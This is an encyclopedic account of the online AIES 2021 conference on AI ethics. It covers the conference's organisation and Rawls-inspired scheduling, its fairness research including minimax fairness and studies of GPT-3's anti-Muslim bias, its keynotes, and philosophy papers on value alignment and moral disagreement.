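# AIES 2021: the fourth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society

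## How the conference was organised and moved online

The AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic meeting about the moral, legal and social questions that artificial intelligence raises. The name refers to two scholarly societies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists present papers there, and both societies keep the proceedings in their digital libraries. The fourth AIES took place entirely online on 19-21 May 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

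The series began in 2018. Its first three meetings were in New Orleans, Honolulu and New York, each time in the city where AAAI was holding its much larger annual conference. In 2021 the two conferences were held separately. AAAI scheduled the main days of its online conference for 4-7 February, and AIES followed in May. AIES's *Fourth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2021) describes the May event as "a virtual conference".

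AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024) lists AAAI as the conference's sponsor, but outside bodies also help pay for it. According to *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* on Kris Yotam's wiki, these included the US National Science Foundation, Google, Lenovo and IBM Research as of 2025, and other recent backers include Sony, eBay, Salesforce, DeepMind and Meta. The 2026 organisers say in AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* that this money keeps registration fees low and pays for student scholarships. Some of the sponsoring companies are also subjects of the research. One 2021 poster, for example, examined how Google, Microsoft and Salesforce write about diversity in their public documents on AI ethics.

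### The chairs and their call for papers

Four programme co-chairs convene AIES each year, drawn from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy. In 2021 they were Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan; Deirdre Mulligan, a scholar of law and technology policy, and Marion Fourcade, a sociologist, both at the University of California, Berkeley; and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University in Canberra. They also edited the proceedings.

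Their call for papers, AIES's *4th AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, opened with the claim that the field had finished its first job. "The early days of shaking us awake are done", the chairs wrote. People now knew that they depended on AI systems, and researchers should go on to a deeper diagnosis and to proposals for change. The chairs asked for seven kinds of work:

- empirical studies of what AI systems do to societies, and of how the public and professionals resist them
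- moral and legal evaluation of those effects
- work on the goals at which designers ought to aim
- technical research on how a machine could represent, acquire and use ethical knowledge
- technical methods for reaching the goals, such as tools that leave a trail for auditors
- changes to the culture and practice of AI development, from employee activism to design with the people affected
- legal and regulatory approaches, including antitrust, data protection and administrative law

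Existential risk, meaning here the risk that AI development could destroy humanity or its future, appears under moral evaluation, as the last example in a line that begins with surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. Alignment with human values appears under goals, where the chairs asked how philosophers should conceptualise it. Both topics were clearly welcome, but each was only one of more than thirty examples, and neither had its own heading.

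The chairs also invited experts who were new to the topic to do original work in their own disciplines by thinking about data and AI. They asked every author to write for readers from other fields.

### Choosing the papers

Authors had until 31 January 2021 to submit. Papers had to be six to ten pages long in AAAI's two-column format, including figures and tables, with extra pages allowed only for references. The limit was about 8,000 words at most, which is short for a law or philosophy article but ordinary for computer science. Authors could attach appendices, but reviewers were free to ignore them. The chairs did not accept work that had already appeared in an archival journal or conference.

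Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Authors had to remove their names and other identifying details from their papers, and state each paper's main disciplines on its first page so that the chairs could find suitable reviewers. This was necessary because the conference was interdisciplinary, and a theorem about classifiers requires different expertise to review than an argument about administrative law.

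Anonymity also mattered because some submissions came from the chairs or people close to them. Mulligan co-wrote the poster on corporate diversity documents, and two fellows of Lazar's research group, Claire Benn and Pamela Robinson, had papers at the conference, according to MINT Research's *4th AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field. The chairs set out no separate procedure for these papers in the call.

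Decisions went out on 7 April, 66 days after the deadline and six weeks before the meeting. In the call, the chairs asked for final versions by 30 April, but AIES's *Important Dates (Main Program)* (2021) lists 5 May. At least one author of each accepted paper had to register for the conference and present the paper.

Once a paper was accepted, the chairs let its authors publish either the full text or a one-page abstract in the proceedings. The abstract had to link to the full paper, and the link had to work for at least two years. Computer scientists treat a conference paper as a finished publication, but many journals in other disciplines will not consider a result that has already appeared in conference proceedings. A philosopher who published a full paper at AIES might therefore have lost the chance of a journal article. Authors who chose the abstract still had to submit a full paper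 and pass the same review.

Few authors seem to have chosen the abstract option. Five accepted papers are listed at one page each in the contents list of the proceedings, dblp's *AIES 2021* (2021), which is consistent with publishing only an abstract. Four of the five are philosophy papers: Robinson on moral disagreement, Kate Vredenburgh on alienation at work, and two on what fairness means. The fifth is about the design of AI for health care. Readers who want the full arguments of these five papers have to look outside the proceedings.

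According to the chairs' foreword, the main track received 278 submissions, from Asia, Africa, Australia, Europe, Canada and the United States, and the chairs accepted 106 of them, or 38%. All the accepted papers had a place in the poster sessions, where authors discuss their work with whoever comes by. The 27 oral papers, 9.7% of submissions and about a quarter of those accepted, were also presented as talks to the whole conference.

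AIES's *Accepted papers* (2021) lists 27 oral papers and 78 posters. The total of 105 matches dblp's count but is one fewer than the foreword's. The page numbers in dblp's contents jump from 280 to 287, which leaves just enough room for a short paper, though nothing identifies what might have been there. A late withdrawal would explain the difference, but that is a guess.

Students had a separate track, with a deadline of 26 March and decisions on 12 April. AIES's *Student Papers* (2021) lists the eight who took part in a single hour on the Friday, with projects ranging from data work in Latin America and consumer protection in Australian housing to causal reasoning in neural networks. Seven of them have two-page abstracts in the proceedings. The eighth, Pegah Nokhiz, was also the first author of an oral paper on economic insecurity, a related subject.

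Daniel Acuna and Lizhen Liang compared the topics and authors at AI ethics conferences with those at traditional computer science venues, in a poster with an abstract in AIES's *Poster session 3* (2021). The ethics conferences included AIES and the larger FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They covered topics that the computer science venues did not, and their range of topics had grown. White authors were more common at the ethics conferences, and the representation of Black researchers was about the same.

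The only distinction that can be confirmed among the main-track papers is selection for a talk. ACM's *Conferences Best Paper Awards 2021* (2021) has no entry for AIES, and the menu of the 2021 conference website has no awards page. However, ACM says its list covers "many" of its conferences, so the chairs may have given a prize that it leaves out.

### What the titles were about

Counting words in the 105 titles on the conference website gives a rough picture of the programme. Each title counts at most once per row of the table, even if the word appears in it several times. Forms such as "unfairness" and "unbiased" count, as do method names such as "FairOD".

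| Word in the title | Oral papers | Posters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a form of "fair" | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| a form of "bias", without "fair" | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| a form of "ethic" | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| "alignment" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "superintelligence" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forty titles, or 38%, contain "fair" or "bias". One of the "bias" titles also contains "ethical", so it appears in two rows. Several titles changed between the website and the proceedings, but this doesn't affect the counts.

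Counting papers by title is imprecise, because it misses some papers on alignment and some on fairness. Robinson's talk on moral disagreement bears on whose values a machine should follow, but its title does not include "alignment". Another talk, on whether arrest records are a valid proxy for offending and how that differs by race, is fairness research but does not have "fairness" in its title. Even a generous recount would leave the proportions about the same. The chairs had invited work on existential risk and alignment, and about one paper in fifty named either subject in its title.

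### Three days on Pacific time

Fees for the online meeting ranged from $60 for a student who paid early to $150 for a late registrant who belonged to neither society (AIES, *Registration*, 2021). The fee covered access to prerecorded material and live sessions.

The chairs ran the conference as a single track, so no sessions overlapped. They grouped the talks by theme and mixed disciplines within each group. In AIES's *Paper session 3* (2021), "The Politics of AI", three talks began fifteen minutes apart on the Wednesday afternoon. The first was a critique of liberal regulation, the second a philosophical argument that some choices are beyond AI, and the third an examination of hidden assumptions in research on fairness and accuracy. In parallel sessions, these talks would probably have drawn separate audiences. Ifeoma Ajunwa, Timnit Gebru and Arvind Narayanan gave keynotes.

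The posters needed a different arrangement because authors and visitors had to be awake at the same time. The organisers ran at least five one-hour poster sessions, and the session lists suggest that each poster was meant to appear in two of them. The table gives the starting times in California, whose time zone the programme used, and in two other places.

| Poster session | Pacific time | Berlin | Canberra |
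|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wed 10:00 | Wed 19:00 | Thu 03:00 |
| 2 | Wed 15:30 | Thu 00:30 | Thu 08:30 |
| 3 | Thu 11:00 | Thu 20:00 | Fri 04:00 |
| 4 | Thu 19:30 | Fri 04:30 | Fri 12:30 |
| 5 | Fri 09:00 | Fri 18:00 | Sat 02:00 |

Patrick Butlin's poster on AI alignment appears in both AIES's *Poster session 1* (2021) and AIES's *Poster session 2* (2021), so researchers in Berlin and Canberra could each visit it at a reasonable hour. The first session, at 10:00 Pacific, was at 19:00 in Berlin and 03:00 in Canberra. The second, at 15:30 Pacific, was at 00:30 in Berlin and 08:30 in Canberra.

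In their foreword, the chairs justified the timetable by appealing to John Rawls, the American political philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they would occupy, so that nobody could choose rules to favour themselves. He argued that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position, and would accept inequalities of wealth and position only where these benefit the worst off. Researchers who tried a version of the thought experiment wrote in Nautilus that participants who did not know their own position were more likely to choose principles for AI that favour the worst off.

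Under utilitarianism, by contrast, the best arrangement is the one with the greatest total benefit. In an invented example, 10:00 Pacific is a pleasant hour for 100 participants, who each score 10, and the middle of the night for ten others, who each score 0. If the chairs schedule everything at 10:00, the total is 1,000 and the worst-off participants have 0. If they spread the sessions out, the majority might drop to 8 each and the minority rise to 7, for a total of 870. A utilitarian would keep the first timetable, while a Rawlsian would choose the second because the worst-off participants go from 0 to 7.

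The chairs said they had chosen to ask the majority to accept a small inconvenience so that the worst off would gain a good deal, rather than to maximise convenience for the greatest number.

This is a loose use of Rawls, whose principles were meant for a society's basic structure, that is, its main political and economic institutions. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Iason Gabriel argues that AI systems increasingly shape that structure, and that Rawlsian standards apply to AI where it does. A three-day conference has no comparable influence. The chairs called their effort only "somewhat more Rawlsian" and offered it as a starting point for discussion.

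Each poster was shown twice, but this did not guarantee everyone a convenient hour. A poster on monitoring AI services for misuse ran in session 1 and again in AIES's *Poster session 5* (2021), which in Canberra meant 03:00 on Thursday and 02:00 on Saturday. Alban Grastien, Claire Benn and Sylvie Thiébaux showed their work in session 2 and in AIES's *Poster session 4* (2021). Both sessions fell in the Australian daytime, which suited Benn, who belonged to Lazar's group, but a visitor in Berlin had to choose between 00:30 and 04:30. The chairs may have been thinking of presenters first when they made such pairings. If they had always paired one of sessions 1, 3 and 5 with either 2 or 4, nearly every poster would have had a workable hour in both Canberra and Berlin.

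The organisers of AAAI's own conference had gone further in February, dividing each main day into three segments that began at 07:30, 15:30 and 23:30 Pacific time. The last segment began in the morning in Berlin and the early evening in Canberra, but Californians had to stay up for it. All five AIES poster sessions fell between 09:00 and 20:30 in California. The AIES schedule did inconvenience the majority, but for participants on the Pacific coast the inconvenience was one evening session.

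### Back to meeting in person

AIES has been held separately from AAAI's winter conference since the online meeting of May 2021. It returned to physical venues in 2022, in Oxford, and went to Montréal in 2023. The seventh edition was in San Jose, California, on 21-23 October 2024, and AIhub's *#AIES2024 conference schedule* (2024) lists three keynotes and a roundtable on teaching. The eighth was in Madrid on 20-22 October 2025, and AIhub's *What's on the programme at #AIES2025?* (2025) lists a panel on competing visions of AI governance. AAAI scheduled the ninth for Malmö, Sweden, on 12-14 October 2026.

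## The keynotes, the panel and the research on fairness

Algorithmic fairness is research on whether automated decisions treat people or groups unjustly, and on how to measure and correct this. It was the largest subject at AIES 2021, and all three keynote speakers discussed it.

In a typical case, a bank trains a program on its past loans and uses it to score new applicants. The program may wrongly turn down more good applicants from one group than from another. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) points out that researchers have dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and no program can satisfy all of them at once.

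### Rawls in a keynote and in an algorithm

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina who studies technology in the workplace, called her keynote "A Veil of Ignorance for Automated Decision-Making". In her abstract, in AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2021), she asked whether Rawls's approach to justice could explain why automated decisions turn out biased and whether it could offer a way forward. She had argued in a law review article the year before that employers who automate hiring to remove human bias can reproduce and amplify it.

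The Rawlsian explanation may be that the people who choose a hiring system usually know it will never score them, so they have little personal reason to worry about the applicants for whom it works worst. Behind the veil of ignorance, they could be one of those applicants, so they would examine how the system treats them before agreeing to use it.

Rawls's veil applies to the people who choose the rules, whereas hiding applicants' race or sex withholds information from the program. People behind the veil still have general knowledge about society, including the knowledge that discrimination exists. A program can still infer race from postcodes even if its data has no column for race.

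Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, built a similar concern for the worst off into an algorithm. Many older methods require a program to have the same error rate for every group. The trouble is that a program can meet this requirement by getting worse for the group it handles well, without getting better for anyone else. Diana and colleagues instead minimise the largest error rate that any group has:

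$$h^{*}=\operatorname{argmin}_{h\in\Delta H}\;\max_{1\le k\le K}\;\epsilon_k(h)$$

Here *h* is a model, Δ*H* is the set of available models and random mixtures of them, and ε with the subscript *k* is the model's average error on group *k*, out of *K* groups. The formula selects the model whose highest group error is lowest.

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and can choose among three models.

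| Model | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total error | 80 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 140 |
| Minimax | 120 (15%) | 44 (22%) | 164 |
| Equal error | 192 (24%) | 48 (24%) | 240 |

A bank that only wants to minimise mistakes would use the first model, which has a 30% error rate for group B. A rule requiring equal error rates would force it to use the third, which is worse for both groups than the second. Diana and colleagues show that, in general, no group has a higher error rate under a minimax solution than under one from the same set of models that equalises the errors.

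To find the minimax model, they set up a repeated game between a "learner" and a "regulator". The regulator attaches a weight to each group, and the learner picks the model with the lowest weighted error. Before the next round, the regulator multiplies each group's weight by an amount that grows with that group's error.

In the illustration, the weights start at the groups' shares of the population, 0.8 and 0.2, so the learner picks the first model. Group B's weight grows faster because its error is higher. Once B has more than about 38% of the total weight, the learner switches to the second model. No weights give the third model the lowest weighted error. The final product is a random draw from all the models picked, and the early picks matter less as the number of rounds grows.

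Coming within a margin *e* of the best possible result takes ln *K* / (2*e*²) rounds, or about 3,500 with two groups (*K* = 2) and a margin of one percentage point. The proof assumes that the learner can always find the best model for the current weights. This is true of linear regression, but no efficient general method exists for yes-or-no classification, where Diana and colleagues call their method a "principled heuristic".

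They also offer a relaxed version, in which the user caps every group's error rate and the algorithm minimises total error within that cap. If the bank accepts a 25% error rate for group B, it can use the minimax model for five-eighths of its decisions and the first model for the rest, making 155 mistakes on average instead of 164.

Their most striking test used COMPAS, a dataset of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The task was to predict which of 4,904 people would reoffend within two years, with groups defined by race and by sex. Under the minimax model, group error rates ran from about 29.5% to 32.5%. A leading method for equalising errors did worse for every group, with rates of 38% or 39%. Diana and colleagues measured these errors on the training data, so the results show how well each method optimises but not how well either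 model would predict reoffending among new defendants.

The method can handle overlapping groups, such as women and Black women. It also doesn't require information about an applicant's group at the time of decision, which matters in credit and insurance, where using that information may be illegal. Diana and colleagues did, however, include group labels among the inputs in their experiments.

### Errors measured against biased records

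Cooper and Abrams, of Cornell University, examined research that assumes a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They found four assumptions about values that researchers in this area tend to leave unstated, and argued that these can make the results less fair. They mostly criticised methods that equalise errors, and their four objections apply to minimax fairness to very different degrees.

Cooper and Abrams object first to treating fairness as equality. They give the example of affirmative action, which treats people unequally to correct for past disadvantage. A measure of strict equality can't represent such a policy. In a footnote, they exempt work based on Rawls from this objection. Minimax fairness avoids the objection for the same reason, since it doesn't require equal errors. But it isn't a form of affirmative action, because it reduces mistakes about a disadvantaged group without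 doing anything else to make up for the disadvantage.

The second assumption is that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed. Cooper and Abrams reply that an accurate decision is often also the fair one, and that talk of the "cost of fairness" puts the burden of proof on fairness alone. This criticism applies in part to Diana and colleagues, who write of the "cost" of fairness and plot curves that trade total error against the largest group error. But both quantities are error rates. They define fairness as accuracy for the group with the highest error rate, so the conflict is between groups of people.

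Some researchers propose easing the trade-off by collecting more information about disadvantaged groups. Cooper and Abrams respond that in the United States these groups, including Black activists, Muslims and immigrants, already face more surveillance than others. The minimax algorithm only reweights existing records, but its reliability on new cases depends on the size of the smallest group in the data, so its users have a reason to gather more records on small minorities.

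The objection about history applies in full. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels in past records, and those labels can be systematically wrong. US lenders long refused loans to qualified Black applicants, and Cooper and Abrams argue that a model trained on such decisions will mistake people who would have repaid for people who would default. In the invented bank above, suppose that 30 of the 200 labels in group B wrongly mark good borrowers as defaulters. A model that reproduced every label would have a measured error of 0% for group B, but the bank would turn away those 30 good borrowers. Minimising the largest group error doesn't help, because the error is measured against the wrong labels. The COMPAS result has the same weakness wherever police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

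Cooper and Abrams want researchers to state their moral assumptions as explicitly as their mathematical ones, and to test whether their conclusions hold when those assumptions change. They also suggest estimating past discrimination and correcting for it, which, as far as they knew, no fairness researcher had tried. They end by asking whether the field should give up the trade-off altogether.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a keynote on benchmark datasets, the shared collections of data that machine learning researchers use to compare their methods. He argued that machine learning relies on these datasets more than most fields do. That reliance also amplifies the harms that come with data, such as violations of privacy and the underrepresentation or erasure of some populations. According to the abstract on AIES's page, benchmark datasets play at least six roles,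 and the possible harms depend on the role. Narayanan aimed to reduce the harms while keeping the scientific value of working with benchmarks.

Diana and colleagues also tested their minimax algorithm on hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as the groups. These data work well for comparing two algorithms, and nobody is wronged if the model does badly in winter. COMPAS can also be used to compare algorithms in a laboratory, but if a court trained a bail tool on it, the arrest practices of one Florida county would affect whether new defendants go to jail.

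### Muslims and violence in GPT-3

Language models learn from far larger and less selective collections. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model at the time of the conference, on more than 570 gigabytes of text, much of it from the web. For *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and let it finish the sentence. Sixty-six of the completions contained words about violence, such as "shooting" or "killing". With "Christians" in place of "Muslims", the figure was around 13% to 15%. The paper appeared in AIES's poster programme, where "I'm Covered in Blood" came before the rest of the title.

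They identified violent completions by matching words against a list, including partial matches, so a completion about two shots of vodka would count as violent. This could inflate the absolute numbers, but it is less likely to explain the gap between religions, since they used the same list for all of them. The completions also varied in weapon, setting and detail, which makes it less likely that GPT-3 was repeating a few memorised headlines.

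In a second test, Abid and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete the analogy "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" 100 times, and did the same for five other religious groups. GPT-3 completed the Muslim analogy with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. It completed the Jewish one with "money" 5% of the time, and no other group had a single stereotype as frequent as the one for Muslims.

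Abid and colleagues tried to counter the association by putting a compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%, and with the six best adjectives it fell to 20%. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it turned the story towards money and expensive meals. Adding a compliment changes the subject more than it removes the association, and Abid and colleagues themselves doubted that it was a general solution.

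OpenAI soon began training its models further to follow instructions and avoid offensive text. According to *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), this reduced violent completions in InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3, but did not remove the bias against Muslims. The reduction was largely limited to prompts that named a religion outright, and much of it had disappeared in ChatGPT.

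Simbeck and Mahran (2025) later looked for the association between Islam and violence inside the models themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. They ran sentences such as "This is the Quran" through five small models and counted how many of the active features also responded to words such as "terrorist". Islam had the largest overlap in all five. In one version of Google's Gemma 2, it shared 22 features with the violent terms, against 17 for each of the other four religions. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the count was 12 against 10 or 11, which is very weak evidence of a difference.

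A test of much newer models had more mixed results. For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) posed as a lifelong member of one religion who felt drawn to another, and wrote to 20 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They covered every pairing of 14 religious identities in both directions, and another model scored the 3,640 replies from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). On average, the models encouraged joining and leaving Islam about equally. They encouraged joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than leaving them, but encouraged leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism more than joining them.

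The average conceals differences between companies' models. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports a negative bias towards Muslims in Grok, from Elon Musk's company, and a positive one in OpenAI's GPT. Israelsen and colleagues use the word "bias" more carefully, since some religions are harder to join than others and a model's advice may reflect that. A model could also give even-handed advice about conversion and still tend to put Muslims into violent stories, which is what Abid and colleagues measured.

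### Who does the research, and who pays for it

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-founder of the organisation Black in AI, argued in the abstract of her keynote, "Moving beyond the Fairness Rhetoric in AI", that the number of papers on fairness kept rising while academics failed to confront the structural issues at the root of the problem. This failure, she wrote, harmed people from the communities that researchers treat as "subjects". Cooper and Abrams asked researchers to formulate the problem better. Gebru went further and called on the research community to push for changes beyond its papers.

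Gebru spoke five months after a public break with Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. The dispute was over a paper on the risks of large language models, which managers wanted her to withdraw or publish without the names of Google staff. She set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a leaving date. In December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately. Google said she had offered to resign and it had accepted. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her, and her biography on the AIES website gives the same account. In late 2021 she founded an independent research institute.

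Her complaint about research "subjects" raises the question of who the researchers are. In their abstract on AIES's website, Daniel Acuna and Lizhen Liang had asked whether the new AI ethics conferences included more women and minorities than computer science, which has long lacked both. Their comparison of authors suggests that, at least on race, the field had not solved this problem among its own researchers, even though it studied racial bias in software.

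In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a poster on AIES's Friday programme, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared what large technology companies do in universities with what tobacco companies did before them. They worried about conflicts of interest among academics because governments rely on them for advice about AI policy. They argued that both industries used research funding for similar ends: to appear socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to steer the questions scientists ask, and to find academics sympathetic to the industry.

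The main objection to this comparison is that cigarette makers paid for research to cast doubt on strong evidence that their product killed people, while technology companies pay for a great deal of ordinary computer science, much of it useful to the public. Technology companies' products also have benefits as well as harms. Many other industries fund university departments too, so using methods similar to the cigarette makers' does not show that technology companies have a similar purpose.

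The objection is a good response to the charge of deliberate deception, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A researcher who depends on a company for money has a reason to avoid some questions, whatever the company intends. The minimax paper is awkward for both sides. All five of its authors had an Amazon affiliation, and four also had posts at the University of Pennsylvania. Nothing in the mathematics favours Amazon, but a company is likely to be more comfortable with research on how to balance errors better than with research on whether it should automate the decision at all. An analogy with tobacco can't test for such an influence. That would require comparing the questions and conclusions of funded researchers with those of similar researchers who had no such funding.

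The conference's panel was about the power of online platform companies over the public, in particular how they use algorithms to decide which content people can see and which to promote. AIES's *Platform Power and AI* (2021) lists the panelists as Taina Bucher from media studies, Aleksandra Korolova from computer science, Cailin O'Connor from philosophy and Nicolas Suzor from law, with Seth Lazar as chair.

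The panel aimed first to establish the facts, including how to separate the effects of recommendation systems from those of other social trends. The speakers would then compare what their disciplines mean by "power", discuss why platforms' use of it matters morally, and consider technical, legal and cultural remedies. Separating these effects is hard because, if people become more hostile to each other while a platform promotes angry posts, the platform may be making them angry or showing angry people what they already want. A regulator would need to know how much of each is happening before choosing a remedy.

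## Papers on value alignment, machine ethics and superintelligence

Value alignment is the problem of deciding which human values AI systems should pursue and making the systems pursue them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI systems should learn what individual people value and base their objectives on it. Patrick Butlin's poster, the only AIES 2021 paper with "alignment" in its title, started from a difficulty with this proposal, which is that one person values things in several ways at once and an AI could learn any of them.

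### Desires, preferences and reward functions

In an invented example, a man who is cutting down on sugar wants ice cream at the supermarket but judges that fruit would be the better purchase, and buys the fruit. His desire is for the ice cream, but his preference, meaning his considered comparison of the two, is for the fruit. An AI shopping for him would buy different things depending on whether it followed his desire or his preference.

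In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considered human reward functions as a target for AI alignment. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a score for the results and learns to repeat what scored well. The reward function is the rule that gives the score. Some psychologists model human learning in the same way, and Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social contact count as good, and injury and illness as bad. Ice cream isn't in the function, so people have to learn to value it.

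This makes the reward function more fundamental than desires or preferences, which depend on circumstances. If nobody had sold ice cream where the man grew up, he wouldn't want any now, but he would still have the same reward function.

Butlin tests any target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. A high-reward life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include friends and family, if high social reward requires real relationships. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing. But psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake, and some researchers suggest this is because progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life could include knowledge and achievement too.

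Butlin then gives three reasons for doubt. First, standard theory treats reward as coming from outside the learner, but a human brain has to generate its own reward signals. On one reading, the "learner" is therefore only a part of the mind, and a machine could give a person a high-reward life by stimulating the brain directly. Second, the relation between reward and pleasure is unsettled. If they are the same, a very pleasant simulation would provide as much reward as a real life, and many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Third, people may learn values through several systems with different reward functions, or the framework may be a poor model of human choice. This third doubt seems the most damaging, because it leaves an AI with no single function to learn.

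Butlin's own examples raise another problem. He counts specific friendships among the things people learn to value, so they are not in the reward function. An AI that served only that function would have no reason to protect someone's oldest friendship if a new one would be equally rewarding.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, later criticised the dominant practice of treating human values as preferences for an AI to satisfy. They propose aligning an AI with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A shopping assistant, for example, would be judged by an agreed standard for good shopping assistants. This avoids having to find the right measure of each person's preferences, but people with different moral views still have to agree on the standards.

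### What to do when people disagree about morality

Pamela Robinson, a philosopher at the Australian National University, studied that difficulty. Some disagreements are easy to classify. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an AI advising them should look for evidence. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, and the AI should look for a compromise. But suppose Emma thinks she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. Robinson assumes that one of them is right, as with the cinema, but a fair compromise is also appealing.

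On her conference poster, Robinson, in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished political solutions, which aim at a fair compromise, from epistemic ones, which aim at the truth. In the journal version, Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls the political kind "compromise solutions" and adds a third kind:

- A moral solution applies a theory or set of principles and largely ignores what the parties think. Robinson puts Rawls's veil of ignorance here, because it asks what people would agree to under ideal conditions.
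- A compromise solution combines the parties' views, for example by voting. One group of researchers asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority for a kidney, and turned the answers into weights for a matching algorithm.
- An epistemic solution treats the parties' views as evidence about what is right.

The last two can differ, as in the case of Emma and Fred. A vote between them would be tied. An AI using an epistemic solution might instead give each a 50% chance of being right and compare the possible mistakes. For example, keeping the money might be a wrong of size 10 if the duty exists, and giving it away a loss of size 1 if it doesn't. Keeping the money would then have an expected moral loss of 5, and giving it away 0.5, so the AI would tell them to give.

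Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest because designers who pick one theory impose it on everyone who rejects it, and those who look for shared principles will eventually reach questions on which people disagree. She does not choose between compromise and epistemic solutions, finding that both can be defended on grounds of public acceptance, predictability, safety, fair procedure and closeness to moral truth.

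The AI also can't just ask people which method they want, since they may disagree about that too. An AI might be unsure whether a law requiring seat belts is right but sure that a vote is the right way to settle it. If its users disagree about using a vote, it needs a method for settling that disagreement, and so on. At some level the designers have to choose a starting point themselves.

Robinson advises choosing the option with the least moral risk, considering both the chance of getting things morally wrong and how much would be lost. Which option that is depends on the case. An AI that inferred people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases and then combined them would probably be riskier than one that consulted moral philosophers about a right to free care. With better information about the public's views, the first AI could be less risky.

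This is sensible, but it doesn't avoid the disagreement, because somebody has to estimate how bad each mistake would be, and Fred would not accept the 10 in the calculation above. Robinson leaves open how to identify and weigh such risks. Her rule is more useful to designers as a way to argue about a system than as a procedure to program into it.

### Choices that no single scale can represent

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) rejects another assumption behind the calculation for Emma and Fred, that every option can be given a number. He relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

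Chang's example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet in which only taste matters. You have tried both and neither tastes better. If they were equal, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it the better choice, because you like pie better with cream. But you may still be unable to say that pie with cream tastes better than the sorbet, in which case the pie and the sorbet were not equal to begin with.

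No single scale can reproduce this pattern. If the pie and the sorbet have different scores, one is better. If they have the same score, any improvement to the pie puts it ahead. Machine learning normally trains a program to optimise one such score, and Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not settle choices between options on a par. People settle them by committing to one option, which on Chang's account can create a new reason. Goodman applies this to algorithmic fairness, where he thinks some rival definitions are on a par. People have to commit to one of them, and a machine can then apply it.

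The best reply is that the argument rules out a single scale and leaves other designs open. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that AI agents built as optimisers can't recognise hard choices, but thinks an ensemble, a group of models working together, might. With two invented scales, the idea could work like this:

| Dessert | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple pie | 8 | 5 |
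| Apple pie with cream | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Lemon sorbet | 6 | 7 |

Both scales rank pie with cream above plain pie. Only one ranks sorbet above pie, and adding cream doesn't change that. A program that chose only when its scales gave the same ranking would reproduce Chang's pattern, and it could leave the remaining choices to a person.

This answers Goodman's argument about recognising hard choices, but his argument about resolving them is stronger. Although a program can always pick at random, Wang argues that an AI would have to change its own objectives to resolve a hard choice as people do, and it is unclear whether anyone should give it that freedom.

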